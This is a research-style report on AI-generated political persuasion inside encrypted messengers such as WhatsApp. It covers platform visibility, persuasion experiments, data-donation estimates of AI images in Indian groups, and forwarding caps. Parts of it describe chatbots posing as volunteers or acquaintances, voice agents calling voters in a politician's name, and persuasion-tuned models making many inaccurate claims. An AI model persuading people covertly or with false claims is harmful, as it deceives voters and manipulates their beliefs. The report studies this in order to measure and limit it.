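# Detecting and limiting AI-generated persuasion in end-to-end encrypted messaging

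## What an encrypted messenger can see, and how AI persuasion travels through it

With end-to-end encryption, only the sender's and recipients' devices hold the keys, so the company that carries a message cannot read it. Meta's WhatsApp, which has about three billion users, encrypts personal chats and calls this way. The company behind an open social network can search posts for propaganda, label them, show them to fewer people or take them down. A messaging company cannot do that to messages it cannot read, so it has to rely on indirect measures, such as limits on forwarding, fact-checking services that users write to, marks of origin inside files, or software on the phone.

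AI-generated persuasion is text, images, audio, video or live conversation that an AI system produces and someone uses to change beliefs or behaviour, whether the content is true or false. How well the indirect measures work against it depends on what the company can still observe and what form the persuasion takes.

### The path of one message

Suppose a man sends a forty-second video to his family's WhatsApp group. His phone encrypts the file and sends it to the company's servers, and each relative's phone decrypts its own copy. According to WhatsApp's *About end-to-end encryption*, encryption and decryption happen entirely on users' devices, with keys that change for every message. Under WhatsApp's *Privacy Policy* (2026), the servers delete a message once they have delivered it and keep an undeliverable one for up to 30 days. They may keep encrypted media for up to 30 days even after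 delivery, partly because recipients often forward it. WhatsApp never has the unencrypted picture, sound or caption, so it cannot tell whether the video contains a birthday greeting or a politician's cloned voice.

WhatsApp does have metadata, meaning data about a message other than its content. It records when people send and receive messages, how often they use the app, their IP address and phone model, the contacts they choose to upload, whom they have blocked and who has blocked them. A server that stores a file can also measure its approximate size, even if the file is encrypted. The company knows which phone numbers belong to which group because it needs this to deliver group messages. Group names, descriptions and profile pictures are not encrypted, and WhatsApp uses them to ban groups that it thinks are sharing, for example, child sexual abuse material.

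WhatsApp says it keeps no general log of who messages whom, but that it can look once it has identified a problem. It gives the example of an account that sends 1,000 messages a minute. So WhatsApp mostly chooses not to record who messages whom. Encryption does not prevent it from doing so, and several measures against bulk senders depend on WhatsApp being able to see this information.

Message content can still reach the company in a few ways. When a user reports a message, WhatsApp receives information about the reporter and the person reported. Anyone in a group can use Meta AI, the company's chatbot, and Meta receives whatever they send it. Many businesses store their customer chats with Meta, and WhatsApp does not count those chats as end-to-end encrypted, so an organisation's persuasive chatbot would not have that encryption if it ran through such an account. Cloud backups can also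 expose messages, though the readable copy may end up with Apple or Google rather than Meta.

All this assumes that WhatsApp encrypts what it says it encrypts, which two lawsuits dispute. A class action filed in early 2026 alleged that Meta can read nearly every user's messages, and in May the Texas attorney general brought a similar suit, as Ars Technica reported in *Texas AG sues Meta over claims that WhatsApp doesn't provide end-to-end encryption* (2026). The cryptographer Matthew Green found no solid evidence in the class action complaint, which he reviewed in Cryptography Engineering's *WhatsApp Encryption, a Lawsuit, and a Lot of Noise*. WhatsApp's source code is closed, but Green points out that specialists can reverse-engineer the app, and that code copying out everyone's messages would almost certainly leave traces in it. On his reasoning, WhatsApp's encryption claim is still more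 likely to be true than false.

### Chats, groups and channels

WhatsApp encrypts group chats in the same way as chats between two people, so every member's phone can read every message and the company cannot. Some groups publish an open invitation link, and anyone who finds it can join, including campaign workers, researchers and journalists. Messages in these public groups are still encrypted, but the encryption keeps out only the company and people who have not joined. Much of what outsiders know about WhatsApp comes from these groups. WhatsApp channels, which are one-to-many broadcasts, are not end-to-end encrypted by default, so the company can moderate them much as it would a public page. However, when a follower copies a channel's video into a family group, the copy is encrypted like any other message in that group.

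This matters for persuasion because political organisations use the different kinds together. *The Era of AI-Generated Election Campaigning is Underway in India* (Shukla, 2024) reports that volunteers of the governing Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) maintain a network of WhatsApp groups whose messages shape political discussion but stay largely out of public view.

Not every popular messenger encrypts by default. Euronews, in *Instagram is dropping end-to-end encrypted chats. This is what is changing* (2026), listed Signal, WhatsApp, Facebook Messenger, Apple's iMessage and Google Messages as those that do. Meta began switching Messenger to default encryption in December 2023, according to the Internet Society. Google Messages has encrypted chats between Android phones for years, using RCS, the format that is replacing SMS. Chats between Android phones and iPhones gained encryption only on 11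 May 2026, when Google (Weber, 2026, *End-to-end encrypted RCS messaging begins rolling out today*) and Apple (*End-to-end encrypted RCS messaging begins rolling out today in beta*, 2026) announced it. This cross-platform encryption started as a beta and works only with supported phone carriers.

Telegram, the large exception, keeps readable copies of ordinary chats on its servers. Techlore notes that users who want end-to-end encryption have to start a separate "secret chat" by hand with each contact. Telegram could therefore search most of the messages it carries. Instagram also offered encrypted messages as an option, but few people used it, and the digital-rights group EFF recorded the end of that option in May 2026.

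### Three forms of AI persuasion

The simplest form is the mass-shared item, a single AI-generated file or text that people forward unchanged. There were many in India's 2024 general election. *AI and Deepfakes Played a Big Role in India's Elections*, in New Lines Magazine, describes a manipulated video in which the actor Ranveer Singh appeared to criticise Prime Minister Narendra Modi, whom he had praised in the original. Because every copy is the same, anyone who has identified one can in principle recognise the rest. Identifying the first copy can be hard, even in public. When a video of Home Minister Amit Shah caused an uproar in the same election, his party called it a deepfake, but it turned out to be ordinary editing.

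Individually written variants are different AI-written versions of one message, each sent to one person or a few. The Indian evidence for these is suggestive but thinner. Campaigns sent personalised videos and texts, and Shukla saw a sample from a nine-person company, Polymath Solutions, in which AI avatars greeted voters by name, in their own language, and asked about problems in their constituency. Neither account establishes how much the message itself changed between voters. A script that changed only the name would count as a mass-shared item for most practical purposes.

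In conversational persuasion, an AI system exchanges messages with a person and adapts its arguments to the replies. Polymath's founder, Divyendra Singh Jadoun, showed Shukla a voice agent that holds two-way phone calls with voters in a politician's name. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) cites reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations now use AI to hold two-way text conversations with voters. One of those reports is a company's case study of a Wisconsin Supreme Court election.

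None of the cases above is a documented use inside an end-to-end encrypted chat. The Indian videos circulated on social media, the voice agent worked by telephone, and the reports of AI texting, as Hackenburg and colleagues summarise them, concern text messaging in general. Researchers can partly fill this gap for mass-shared items by joining public groups or asking users to donate messages, then counting what they find. These methods would miss a chatbot that talks to one person at a time in an encrypted chat unless that person reported it or showed someone, so the lack of a documented case is weak evidence that this kind of persuasion is not happening.

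### How well AI persuades

The largest body of evidence comes from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025). Between December 2024 and May 2025, 76,977 adults in Britain chatted with one of 19 language models instructed to argue for a fixed position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after the chat, which lasted nine minutes on average. In the average condition, participants moved 9.4 points further towards the model's position than people who had no such conversation. When the model, prompt and training were all optimised for persuasion, the estimated effect was 15.9 points, and 26.5 among people who had initially disagreed. One month after talking to GPT-4o, participants retained between 36 and 42 percent of the change.

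For messaging, a secondary comparison in the British experiments may matter more than the main result. Some participants read a 200-word text by the same model instead of talking with it. Conversation beat the text by 2.9 points (41 percent) for GPT-4o and 3.6 points (52 percent) for GPT-4.5, so the text alone had an effect of roughly seven points. That is considerable for a text anyone can forward with two taps. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) also found, in three experiments with 4,829 people, that AI-written messages shift policy attitudes. It is less settled whether conversation adds much. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither interactive nor tailored messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The British experiments are much larger and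 deserve more weight on interaction.

The two teams roughly agree about tailoring. In the British data, giving the model information about the person added 0.43 points on average, and never more than one point with any method. So writing each voter a personal message makes a propagandist only slightly more persuasive. The practical benefit is that a thousand differently worded messages are harder to filter, because there is no single text to match.

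Models were more persuasive when told to supply facts and evidence. That prompt produced a 10.6-point shift, against 8.3 for one that only told the model to be as persuasive as it could. In the most persuasive configurations, the models made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, and nearly 30 percent of them were inaccurate. The researchers also raised the effect of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about six points to nine by having a second model score candidate replies and pick the best. That put it level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A model of that size can run on a laptop, where no AI company can watch for misuse, although the scoring model in this experiment was a version of GPT-4o.

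Hause Lin, David Rand and colleagues tested whether chatbots could sway voters in real elections, in experiments that *Nature* published in December 2025. Their US study recruited 2,306 people before the 2024 presidential vote and paired each with a chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, *Artificial intelligence*, 2025). *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that the pro-Harris bot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, about four times the effect of traditional campaign advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020. The pro-Trump bot moved likely Harris voters less, by 1.51 points according to Waldron and 2.3 according to Gabriela Czarnek, one of the researchers, in Science in Poland's *AI chatbots can sway voters more than traditional political ads*.

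The effects were larger outside the United States. Among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, the bots moved opposition voters by about 10 points. Stopping the model from using facts reduced its effect here too, by more than half in Canada and by 78 percent in Poland. *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* (Science News) reports that the American effects were weaker but still present a month later, and *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find* (News Central TV) reports that about a third of the effect remained. Few respondents reported a different voting intention. In the same report, Rand put the share at one in 25 in the United States and one in 10 in Canada and Poland.

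In four 2026 studies, Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with skilled human persuaders. The studies covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants, who did not learn whether their partner was a person or a machine. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had prepared for hours and stood to win up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points, and AI moved it by 4.6 points more. Among people who began opposed to the position, 48 percent of those who talked to AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 percent across the groups of human persuaders. In a separate test with real money, AI raised donations to Save the Children by 21 pence in the pound compared with a neutral chat, while professional fundraisers raised them by about 7 pence.

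Without limits, the AI replied in under a second, with 294 words on average. When the researchers held it to about 55 words and a minute and a half per reply, as the debaters wrote, it lost its lead over the debaters, who had been coached by then. A bot that poses as a volunteer or a new acquaintance in an encrypted chat has to write like one, and people don't send 300-word replies within a second. So an undercover bot probably persuades about as well as a very good human debater, but it can still hold thousands of such conversations at once.

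The effects of AI persuasion also fade. The team contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, and found that the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither had a detectable effect on donations after about four and a half months. A single conversation long before an election would therefore have little effect by the time people vote, though nobody yet knows whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate.

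### From a paid survey to a private chat

All of these people had agreed to take part, and the British participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to answer surveys. In the 2026 studies they earned about £12 an hour, and the typical conversation on political issues lasted 14 minutes. Someone who gets a WhatsApp message from an unknown number has no reason to stay that long. Most such messages probably go unanswered, and the recipient can block or report the sender. Both Hackenburg teams call this a serious limit on their results, and Rand told Waldron that getting people to engage with a bot at all is "a high bar to clear".

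Suspicion of the sender could lower the effect further. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026), ChatGPT tried to correct people's economic misconceptions over three rounds of conversation, and it persuaded them less when they believed it was politically biased. A voter who suspects that a friendly stranger works for the other party may react similarly. Simply labeling a message as AI-written seems to do much less. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which such labels did not reduce persuasion.

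For a message from a relative, the experiments may well err in the other direction and understate the effect. An aunt who forwards a cloned voice message is not holding a nine-minute debate, so the better guide is the effect of about seven points for a text that people simply read. But her family also knows and trusts her, which was not true of the senders in the experiments. The 2026 paper acknowledges that text messages between people who know each other can be unusually effective, citing a study of friends texting friends to vote in the 2018 US midterms. Shukla found that "AI-generated" disclaimers did little in India to stop emotionally charged content from trusted people. No experiment described here tested an AI-made item sent by a trusted person, although most AI persuasion in a family group would arrive that way.

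The total effect of AI persuasion also depends on how many people see it. Hackenburg and colleagues note that exposure to digital content varies far more than its persuasiveness does. A mediocre voice clone that reaches ten million phones can have more effect overall than a superb chatbot that gets four thousand strangers to reply. The laboratory figures are best taken as estimates of what AI can do once it has someone's attention, and most of the measures open to a messaging company make that attention harder to get.

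### Four privacy questions

Any such measure may reduce users' privacy, including that of the great majority who never send propaganda. To assess the loss, one can ask what information leaves the device, who learns it, whether the user can decline, and whether someone could use the mechanism on other content without users noticing.

The report button is the mildest case. When a user reports a message, WhatsApp receives its content and information about both parties, while unreported messages stay on the phone. A contractor in the United States that helps sort harmful material for WhatsApp's reviewers also receives certain reported images. The sender, unlike the person reporting, has not chosen to share the message and cannot opt out, though any recipient could always have taken a screenshot. The button would be hard to repurpose secretly for other content, because it sends nothing until a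 user presses it.

Software can also check every message on the phone against a list of banned files. It might send nothing off the device unless it finds a match, which sounds more private than a report button. But if the check is built into the app, users can refuse it only by leaving the app, and whoever controls the list can add a protest leaflet as easily as a deepfake. Few users of a closed-source app would be able to notice such a change. WhatsApp publicly opposes both this scanning and "traceability", the power to find out who first sent a message, as threats to private conversation.

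## Measuring AI-generated content without reading private chats

Whether a countermeasure justifies the loss of privacy depends partly on how much AI-generated persuasion the chats contain. WhatsApp cannot count it, but researchers can estimate it by joining groups or asking members to share their copies of the messages. The two methods reach different chats and raise different problems of consent. Much of the disagreement about how common AI content is on WhatsApp comes from differences in what researchers sampled.

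### Joining public groups

For *Images and misinformation in political groups*, Garimella and Eckles (2020) searched Facebook, Twitter and Google for invitation links to WhatsApp groups before India's 2019 election, using the names of parties, religious groups and politicians as keywords. They discarded links unrelated to politics, joined more than 5,000 groups and saved everything posted there over nine months. This gave them over five million messages from more than 250,000 users, including 1.6 million images.

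Software can join the groups automatically, as *Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?* (2019) describes for political groups in Brazil, India and Indonesia, so the method takes little work even at large scale. *From Fake News to Real Protests* covers 13 million messages from 1,444 Brazilian political groups. In *Monitor de WhatsApp 2.0*, Silva, Kansaon and colleagues present a website that ranks the most shared images, videos, audio and texts in such groups so that journalists can follow them in real time.

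Garimella and Eckles asked three journalists to label 500 randomly chosen images and the 2,000 most shared. After weighting the two sets to represent the whole collection, they estimated that about 13 percent of image shares were misinformation. Among the most shared images alone, it was 26 percent, so a sample of viral content does not represent content in general. The journalists could not classify about 42 percent of shares without further research, so the true share of misinformation could be much higher. These images predate today's image generators. About a third of the misinformation was old photographs presented out of context, and about a tenth was photographs altered with ordinary editing.

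Nobody outside WhatsApp has a list of its groups, so researchers cannot tell which ones they missed. About 24 percent of the groups in the 2019 collection belonged to the BJP or to religious groups that loosely supported it, and only 5 percent to the main opposition party, Congress. Garimella and Eckles warn that their percentages may not apply to WhatsApp as a whole. The collection also misses family groups, because families don't publish invitation links. Still, more than one in six Indian WhatsApp users belonged to a public political group, according to a 2018 survey cited in *Tiplines to Combat Misinformation on Encrypted Platforms* (2021). Tiplines provide another sample, but only of messages that somebody already doubted.

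Consent is the main weakness of collecting data by joining groups. *AI-Driven Disinformation and Political Influence on WhatsApp in South Africa's 2024 Elections* (Gondwe, 2025) studied 47 politically active groups, some open and some closed. For closed groups, the research team asked administrators for permission and had them tell members about the observer. Research assistants joined open groups through a link, and some members may never have known they were being observed. The team removed users' identities before analysis and collected no one-to-one messages. A university ethics board approved these methods.

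Joining public groups does rather badly on the four privacy questions. Researchers receive everything that members post, along with the membership list. Members could avoid this by leaving, but most don't know it is happening. A police officer or a party worker can join in the same way, and the only trace is one more unfamiliar phone number in a list of several hundred. The method cannot reach a group without a link or an administrator's permission, which protects private chats.

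### Asking users to donate their groups

In data donation, consenting users share messages from their own phones, usually with identities removed. *WhatsApp Explorer* (Garimella and Chauchard, 2024) describes the main tool for this on WhatsApp. An interviewer visits a potential donor, explains the study with a flyer and asks for consent. A donor who agrees scans a QR code using the WhatsApp function that normally links a phone to a computer. The interviewer's tablet then lists the donor's groups. Those with at least four members and at least 15 messages in the past two weeks are already ticked, and the donor unticks any they would rather keep private. The donor can share the past two months of messages, the next two, or both. Donors cannot share one-to-one chats, which never appear on the list. The connection ends automatically after two months, and donors receive a reward such as phone credit.

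Software from Google replaces names, phone numbers and email addresses with codes, and the researchers later delete the key that links codes to people. Other software on the researchers' server blurs faces and number plates, and the team then deletes the originals. The team may leave an image unblurred if it appears in at least five donated groups and a member of the core team has checked that it contains no personal data. Research staff then look for what the software missed, such as street signs, tattoos and distinctive clothing.

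This anonymisation has to make up for the fact that most of the people involved never consented. The median group in the Indian pilot had 104 members, so one person agreed without the other 103 knowing. Garimella and Chauchard consider it impractical to ask every member. They rely instead on anonymisation and on the provision in European data protection law for research in the public interest, though they admit that perfect anonymisation is impossible.

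Besides the chosen groups, the tool collects the donor's address book and records whom the donor has exchanged messages with. Only the core research team has access to the data, although the interviewer may glimpse the names of groups. Donors can decline or withdraw at any stage, but the other members of their groups cannot. Donors also depend heavily on the researchers' honesty not to collect other content, because the underlying software library can read the linked account's chats in general and the people who run the tool choose to limit it to larger groups. A dishonest version could copy private conversations too, with little to alert the donor beyond an entry in WhatsApp's list of linked devices. This would affect only people who had agreed to link their phones and those they talk to, whereas a scanner built into the app would affect everyone who uses it.

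Finding donors is hard. In August 2023 the researchers approached randomly selected people in one district of Uttar Pradesh, India, but stopped after six days because fewer than 15 percent donated. That rate overstates people's reluctance, since more than half of those contacted had no smartphone, had no internet data or hardly used WhatsApp. The team then switched to quotas. It hired many recruiters in different places, and each found a few donors near home to match a set demographic mix. In the Indian pilot, 379 donors donated data from 1,094 WhatsApp groups.

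Even when quotas balance the donors, the donated groups can remain unbalanced. Upper-caste donors belonged to many more large, active groups than lower-caste donors did, so their groups weigh more in the data. A full donation also covered only about 2 percent of a person's chats, although these were among the more active ones. The average Indian donor had about 140 one-to-one chats and 16 groups, of which only 3.3 met the rules for donation.

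### What the Uttar Pradesh images showed

*The hype versus the reality of generative AI in elections* (Chauchard and Garimella, 2026) provides the best measurement so far of AI content inside WhatsApp. Through WhatsApp Explorer, 3,547 people in nine districts of Uttar Pradesh donated data covering about 6,500 groups, 5.5 million messages and 2.1 million images. The messages date from March to July 2024, which includes all of that year's general election.

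Liu, Rahimian and Garimella (2025), in *Structural Dynamics of Harmful Content Dissemination on WhatsApp*, describe what appears to be the same donation, or most of it. They say the team picked villages at random and used census figures to set quotas for age, caste and religion, but not for gender. They date the messages from October 2023 to June 2024. If that is right, many of the images were sent well before the campaign, when parties had less reason to make propaganda.

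Two million images were too many to inspect by eye, so Chauchard and Garimella analyzed a random tenth of them, about 210,000. Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, first picked out images that might be AI-generated. OpenAI's GPT-4o then checked those, and human experts reviewed the remaining 3,158. The experts judged 0.7 percent of the sample to be AI-generated. False positives should be few because people looked at every image in that count.

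Missed images are a bigger problem, because nobody reviewed most of what the first model threw out. To estimate how many AI images it missed, the researchers tested it on an outside collection of known AI-generated and real images, and audited some of the images it had discarded. The correction itself is a single division:

true share = detected share ÷ fraction of AI images caught

The researchers estimated that about 1.1 percent of the images were AI-generated. The filter found AI images equal to 0.7 percent of the sample, so the researchers must have assumed that it caught about 64 percent of all AI images (0.7 ÷ 1.1). In a sample of 210,000, that means it found roughly 1,470 AI images and missed about 800.

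The 95 percent interval around the corrected figure runs from 0.9 to 1.8 percent. By the same division, the filter would have caught 78 percent of AI images at the lower limit and only 39 percent at the upper. Almost all of the uncertainty is about the filter, because random sampling error with 210,000 images would add only a few hundredths of a percentage point. The correction also covers only the first stage, so the total still leaves out any AI images that GPT-4o or the human experts wrongly cleared, and 1.1 percent is best read as a minimum.

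Most of these images had nothing to do with elections. About 67 percent were what the researchers call phatic images, such as good-morning greetings and pictures of gods, which people send to keep in touch. Another 23 percent were art or entertainment. Only 3.7 percent were explicitly political. Hate speech accounted for about 1 percent, and misinformation was rare.

Taking 3.7 percent of 1.1 percent gives 0.04 percent, or about 4 political AI images in every 10,000. An average donor's groups contributed around 590 images, so there was about one political AI image for every four donors. This assumes that the images the researchers missed were as likely to be political as the ones they found. They may have been more likely to be, since someone who wants to deceive voters has a reason to make a picture look real, and realistic pictures are harder to catch. But even if the missed images were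 three times as likely to be political, the total would be 7 in 10,000.

A broader definition of "political" would change the result more, because the 3.7 percent covers only explicit politics, and a heroic portrait of a Hindu god can be both a greeting and nationalist propaganda. AI images were about twice as common in religious groups and in groups supporting the BJP or Hindutva, the Hindu nationalist movement, as expected from those groups' share of the sample. Of the few images that openly took a party's side, 84 percent favoured the BJP, which already had the strongest network of WhatsApp groups.

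AI images were also less likely than other images to become highly forwarded, WhatsApp's status for messages that have passed through a chain of at least five forwards. Chauchard and Garimella suggest that their synthetic look puts people off. That is plausible for the typical AI image of 2024, a glossy greeting card. But the lower forwarding rate is little guide to how a convincing fake of a politician would spread, because there were too few political AI images to affect the average much, and any fake that the filter missed was counted as an ordinary image.

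### Other samples, other denominators

An earlier Indian sample gave a similar result. Garimella's *Generative AI and Political Discourse* examined about 2,000 highly forwarded items from August to October 2023, donated by some 400 people. He found fewer than a dozen made with AI (under 0.6 percent), and no AI-written text that he could recognise. The AI-made items included pictures of a futuristic railway station passed off as the new one in Ayodhya, and a video of a muscular monk denouncing Muslims. A further study from Uttar Pradesh, cited in Tech Policy Press' *India's Experiments with AI in the 2024 Elections*, found that 1 percent of 1,858 viral messages from 500 people were made with AI.

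These samples are too small to show much about political content. At the 2024 rate, 2,000 images would contain about one political AI image. Garimella found several items that he classed as misleading or as Hindu supremacist, but he included videos and defined politics more broadly. He argues that looking only at viral items is a safe shortcut, because anything that spreads widely should turn up in somebody's donation. That is reasonable for mass-shared items, but it leaves out nearly everything people send. In Liu and colleagues' data, only about 74,000 of more than five million messages were highly forwarded.

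Ordinary misinformation is far more common than AI content in viral messages. Garimella, Cintaqia and colleagues (2025), in *Global Patterns of Viral Content on WhatsApp*, collected 1,391 highly forwarded messages from private groups in three countries. Misinformation made up more than 25 percent of them in India, 30 percent in Indonesia and 10 percent in Colombia. The people who donated the messages were 31 young Hindu men from one Indian village, 74 Indonesian students recruited through a Twitter account, and 75 Colombians who were probably more educated and left-leaning than average, so the differences between the countries mean little. But sampling bias is unlikely to explain a gap as large as that between 1 percent for AI content and 25 percent for misinformation.

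Gondwe's account of South Africa's 2024 election seems at first to contradict the Indian results. He describes political groups as "saturated" with convincing AI-generated content and follows three deepfakes of Joe Biden threatening sanctions if the African National Congress won, Donald Trump endorsing the uMkhonto weSizwe party, and the rapper Eminem supporting the Economic Freedom Fighters. He reports over 158,000 views for the Trump video and 173,000 for the Eminem one. Those views presumably came from open platforms, since he also says that nobody can measure viewership on WhatsApp.

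The gap exists partly because the studies counted different things. Gondwe followed striking videos through groups he had chosen for their politics, and one video posted in twenty groups can seem to be everywhere even if it makes up a tiny part of their traffic. Chauchard and Garimella counted every image in a random sample from many kinds of large groups. But the choice of groups cannot explain the whole gap, because AI images were only about twice as concentrated in the Indian religious and nationalist groups, which would still leave them at around 2 percent. South African groups may really have received more AI content, or a few memorable deepfakes may have left a stronger impression than their number warranted. The three videos show that an AI-made item can spread widely within WhatsApp even when such items are rare.

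More recent evidence from Brazil shows that AI content has become more common among the items that fact-checkers examine. Agência Brasil's *AI-created fake content in Brazil more than triples from 2024 to 2025* (2026) reports that the fact-checking organisation Lupa checked 39 AI-made items in 2024, or 4.6 percent of all its checks, and 159 in 2025, or 25 percent. The share of these items with an ideological slant rose from 33 to almost 45 percent, or from about 13 items to about 70.

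Fact-checkers pick claims that are false, popular and newsworthy rather than sampling at random, and staff who have learned to look for AI will find more of it. AI's 25 percent share of Lupa's checks is therefore not an estimate of its share of content on WhatsApp. WhatsApp's share of the misinformation in Lupa's records also fell from almost 90 percent to 46 percent, which Lupa attributes to misinformation spreading across more platforms. The rise in AI's share of checks is still too steep to dismiss, because Lupa is unlikely to have become four times as good at spotting AI within a year.

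Two counts of AI-made political content from Brazil's 2026 election year don't include the total amount of political content, so they can't show what proportion was AI-made, let alone in encrypted chats. Lupa and FAAP, a São Paulo university, found at least 40 viral AI-made political videos and images between February and June, according to OECD's *AI-Generated Political Deepfakes Spread Misinformation Ahead of Brazil's Election* (2026). Detection tools often failed to identify them. Jornal de Brasília's *Levantamento aponta uso indevido de IA em conteúdos políticos* (2026) reports another survey, which found 413 AI-made political items on social networks between 1 January and 16 August.

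Open platforms had higher shares of AI-generated content even in 2024. In *Prevalence, Sharing Patterns, and Spreaders of Multimodal AI-Generated Content on X*, Chen, Ye and colleagues (2025) judged about 12 percent of images and 1.4 percent of texts about that year's US presidential election to be AI-generated. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025) reports shares between zero and 34 percent for political topics on TikTok in Spain, Germany and Poland. These percentages are not directly comparable with those for WhatsApp, because the samples cover only posts about particular subjects, while WhatsApp groups also contain many everyday personal messages and photos. But people copy videos from TikTok and X into their chats, so content that is common on those platforms will probably reach WhatsApp too.

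### Why the share may be higher now

The Uttar Pradesh images are more than two years old, and the filter was worst at catching photorealistic AI images, which have since become easy to make. It caught 98 percent of test images from Stable Diffusion XL, an older generator, but only 49 percent of those from the more photorealistic FLUX.1, which came out in August 2024, after the donation had ended. If the same filter found 0.7 percent again today, and all the AI images were as hard to detect as those from FLUX.1, the true share would be about 1.4 percent. It would be higher with still better generators, so the share detected could stay the same while the true share rose.

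The anonymisation may also hide some fakes. Detecting a swapped face requires a visible face, and WhatsApp Explorer blurs the faces in most images. It makes an exception for images found in five or more groups, so detectors can still check widely shared images. But if a deepfake circulated in only two or three of the donated groups, its most revealing part, the face, would probably be blurred.

Chauchard and Garimella give several reasons why campaigns made so little use of AI in 2024. The tools took effort, simple edits and old footage were cheaper and more persuasive, and viewers distrusted the glossy look. These reasons have become weaker as image and video generators have improved. They also say that a party needs a network of people who will pass its material on. That reason should last longer, because better software does not supply such a network.

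The study also measured only images. Liu and colleagues found that text made up about half of the messages they counted, and videos another 8 percent. When Garimella found no AI-written text in 2023, he suggested that either AI was still poor at writing Hindi or people cannot recognise AI text. Language models now write fluent Hindi, so only the second explanation remains, and it applies to any study that relies on human readers.

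Individually written variants are even harder to find. Researchers identify widely shared content by grouping near-identical copies or by looking for WhatsApp's forwarding label, but a message written for a single voter has no copies and no label. Conversational persuasion takes place in one-to-one chats, which WhatsApp Explorer excludes by design. The 1.1 percent figure therefore does not measure either form, and neither would a much larger data donation under the same rules.

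Repeating the Uttar Pradesh donation would at least show whether AI images have become more common, provided that the researchers also ran the new detector on the old images. Otherwise they could not tell a change in the chats from a change in the detector. To find chatbots, they would have to relax the ban on collecting one-to-one chats, perhaps only for conversations started by an unknown number. Donors might be happy to share those, but some of the strangers would be people who had never agreed to take part.

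## Capping how far messages can be forwarded

A forwarding cap limits how many chats a user can forward a message to at once. The app applies the cap to every message, whether true or false, human or AI-made, so the company doesn't need to recognise AI content or estimate how much of it is circulating. WhatsApp has tightened its caps four times since 2018, and several research teams have studied the effects of caps and the labels that accompany them.

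### How a phone counts forwards

WhatsApp's servers cannot read a message, but the phone that forwards it can. WABetaInfo's *How forwarding works on WhatsApp* describes a hidden counter that travels inside the message and goes up by one with each forward. The counter does not record who sent the message before. After the first forward, the recipient's phone reads a count of one and labels the message "Forwarded". At five forwards, the phone shows a double arrow and the label "Forwarded many times", according to WhatsApp's *How to prevent the spread of misinformation*. The app then applies a stricter cap on forwarding the message.

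The counter measures the length of a forwarding chain, not a message's popularity. If a party worker uploads a video to 500 groups himself, all 500 copies start at zero. But a prayer that passes from one person to the next can become highly forwarded after reaching six people. Long chains are rare. Of the messages from Uttar Pradesh for which Liu and colleagues report a forwarding score, 76 percent had never been forwarded and 17 percent had been forwarded only once.

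### From 256 chats to one

WhatsApp originally let users forward a message to 256 chats at once. In July 2018, after rumours had contributed to roughly a dozen deaths from mob violence in India since May, the company cut the limit to 20 chats worldwide and five in India (Poynter, 2018). In India it also removed the quick-forward button beside pictures, videos and audio. WhatsApp's *More changes to forwarding* explains that India got stricter rules because people there forward more than in any other country. WhatsApp extended the five-chat limit worldwide in January 2019.

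On 7 April 2020, early in the coronavirus pandemic, WhatsApp restricted highly forwarded messages to one chat at a time. In its latest tightening, in May 2022, it stopped users from sending any previously forwarded message to more than one group at a time, according to the company's answers in Mozilla Foundation's *WhatsApp responds to our elections questions*. That rule concerns groups, so users can apparently still add individual contacts up to the general limit of five.

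Meta's *Keeping WhatsApp Personal and Private* (2020) says that total forwards fell by 25 percent worldwide after the earlier limits. BGR's *WhatsApp says sharing limits help stop the spread of fake news* (2020) quotes a company spokesperson as saying that highly forwarded messages had fallen by 70 percent less than three weeks after the one-chat limit began.

Neither figure measures the spread of false messages, because WhatsApp cannot tell which forwards were false. Both figures also leave out copies. If a user saves a video and sends it as a new message, the number of forwards goes down while the number of viewers stays the same, so evading the limit would make it appear to work. The 70 percent figure may also overstate the limit's effect, because Meta introduced the limit after a surge in forwarding, and some of that surge might have subsided anyway.

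For six months the limit was five in India and 20 elsewhere, so WhatsApp could have made a better comparison by setting the change in forwarding in India against the change in other countries. In the company statement in *WhatsApp Tackling Fake News by Limiting Your Ability to Forward Messages* (Meyer, 2019), WhatsApp says only that the limit "significantly reduced" forwarding around the world.

### When a cap stops a message

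A simple calculation from epidemiology shows why the same cap can stop one message and barely affect another. Let R be the average number of new readers that each reader brings in:

R = p × k × m

Here p is the chance that a reader forwards the message, k is the number of chats they forward it to, and m is the number of new readers in each chat. If R is above 1, each round of forwarding reaches more people than the last. If it is below 1, the message dies out. With an illustrative p of 0.01, so that one reader in a hundred forwards the message, R comes out as follows:

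| New readers per chat (m) | 20 chats (k = 20) | 5 chats (k = 5) | 1 chat (k = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 20 | 5 | 1 |

Suppose 1,000 people see a fake video first. In small chats with a forwarding limit of 20, the tenth round of forwarding alone would reach about a million people. With a limit of five, the video would reach about 2,000 people in total, including the first thousand. But in chats with 100 new readers each, R is 5 even with the lower limit, and the video keeps spreading until it runs out of new viewers. About half of the donated Indian groups were at least that large.

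The cap limits how many chats a message can be forwarded to, but its spread depends on how many people read it. The 2022 rule partly corrects this. Someone who forwards an already forwarded video to one group of 100 and four individual contacts reaches 104 new readers instead of 500, which lowers R from 5 to 1.04. Limiting total recipients would be more direct, and the phone already has each group's member count.

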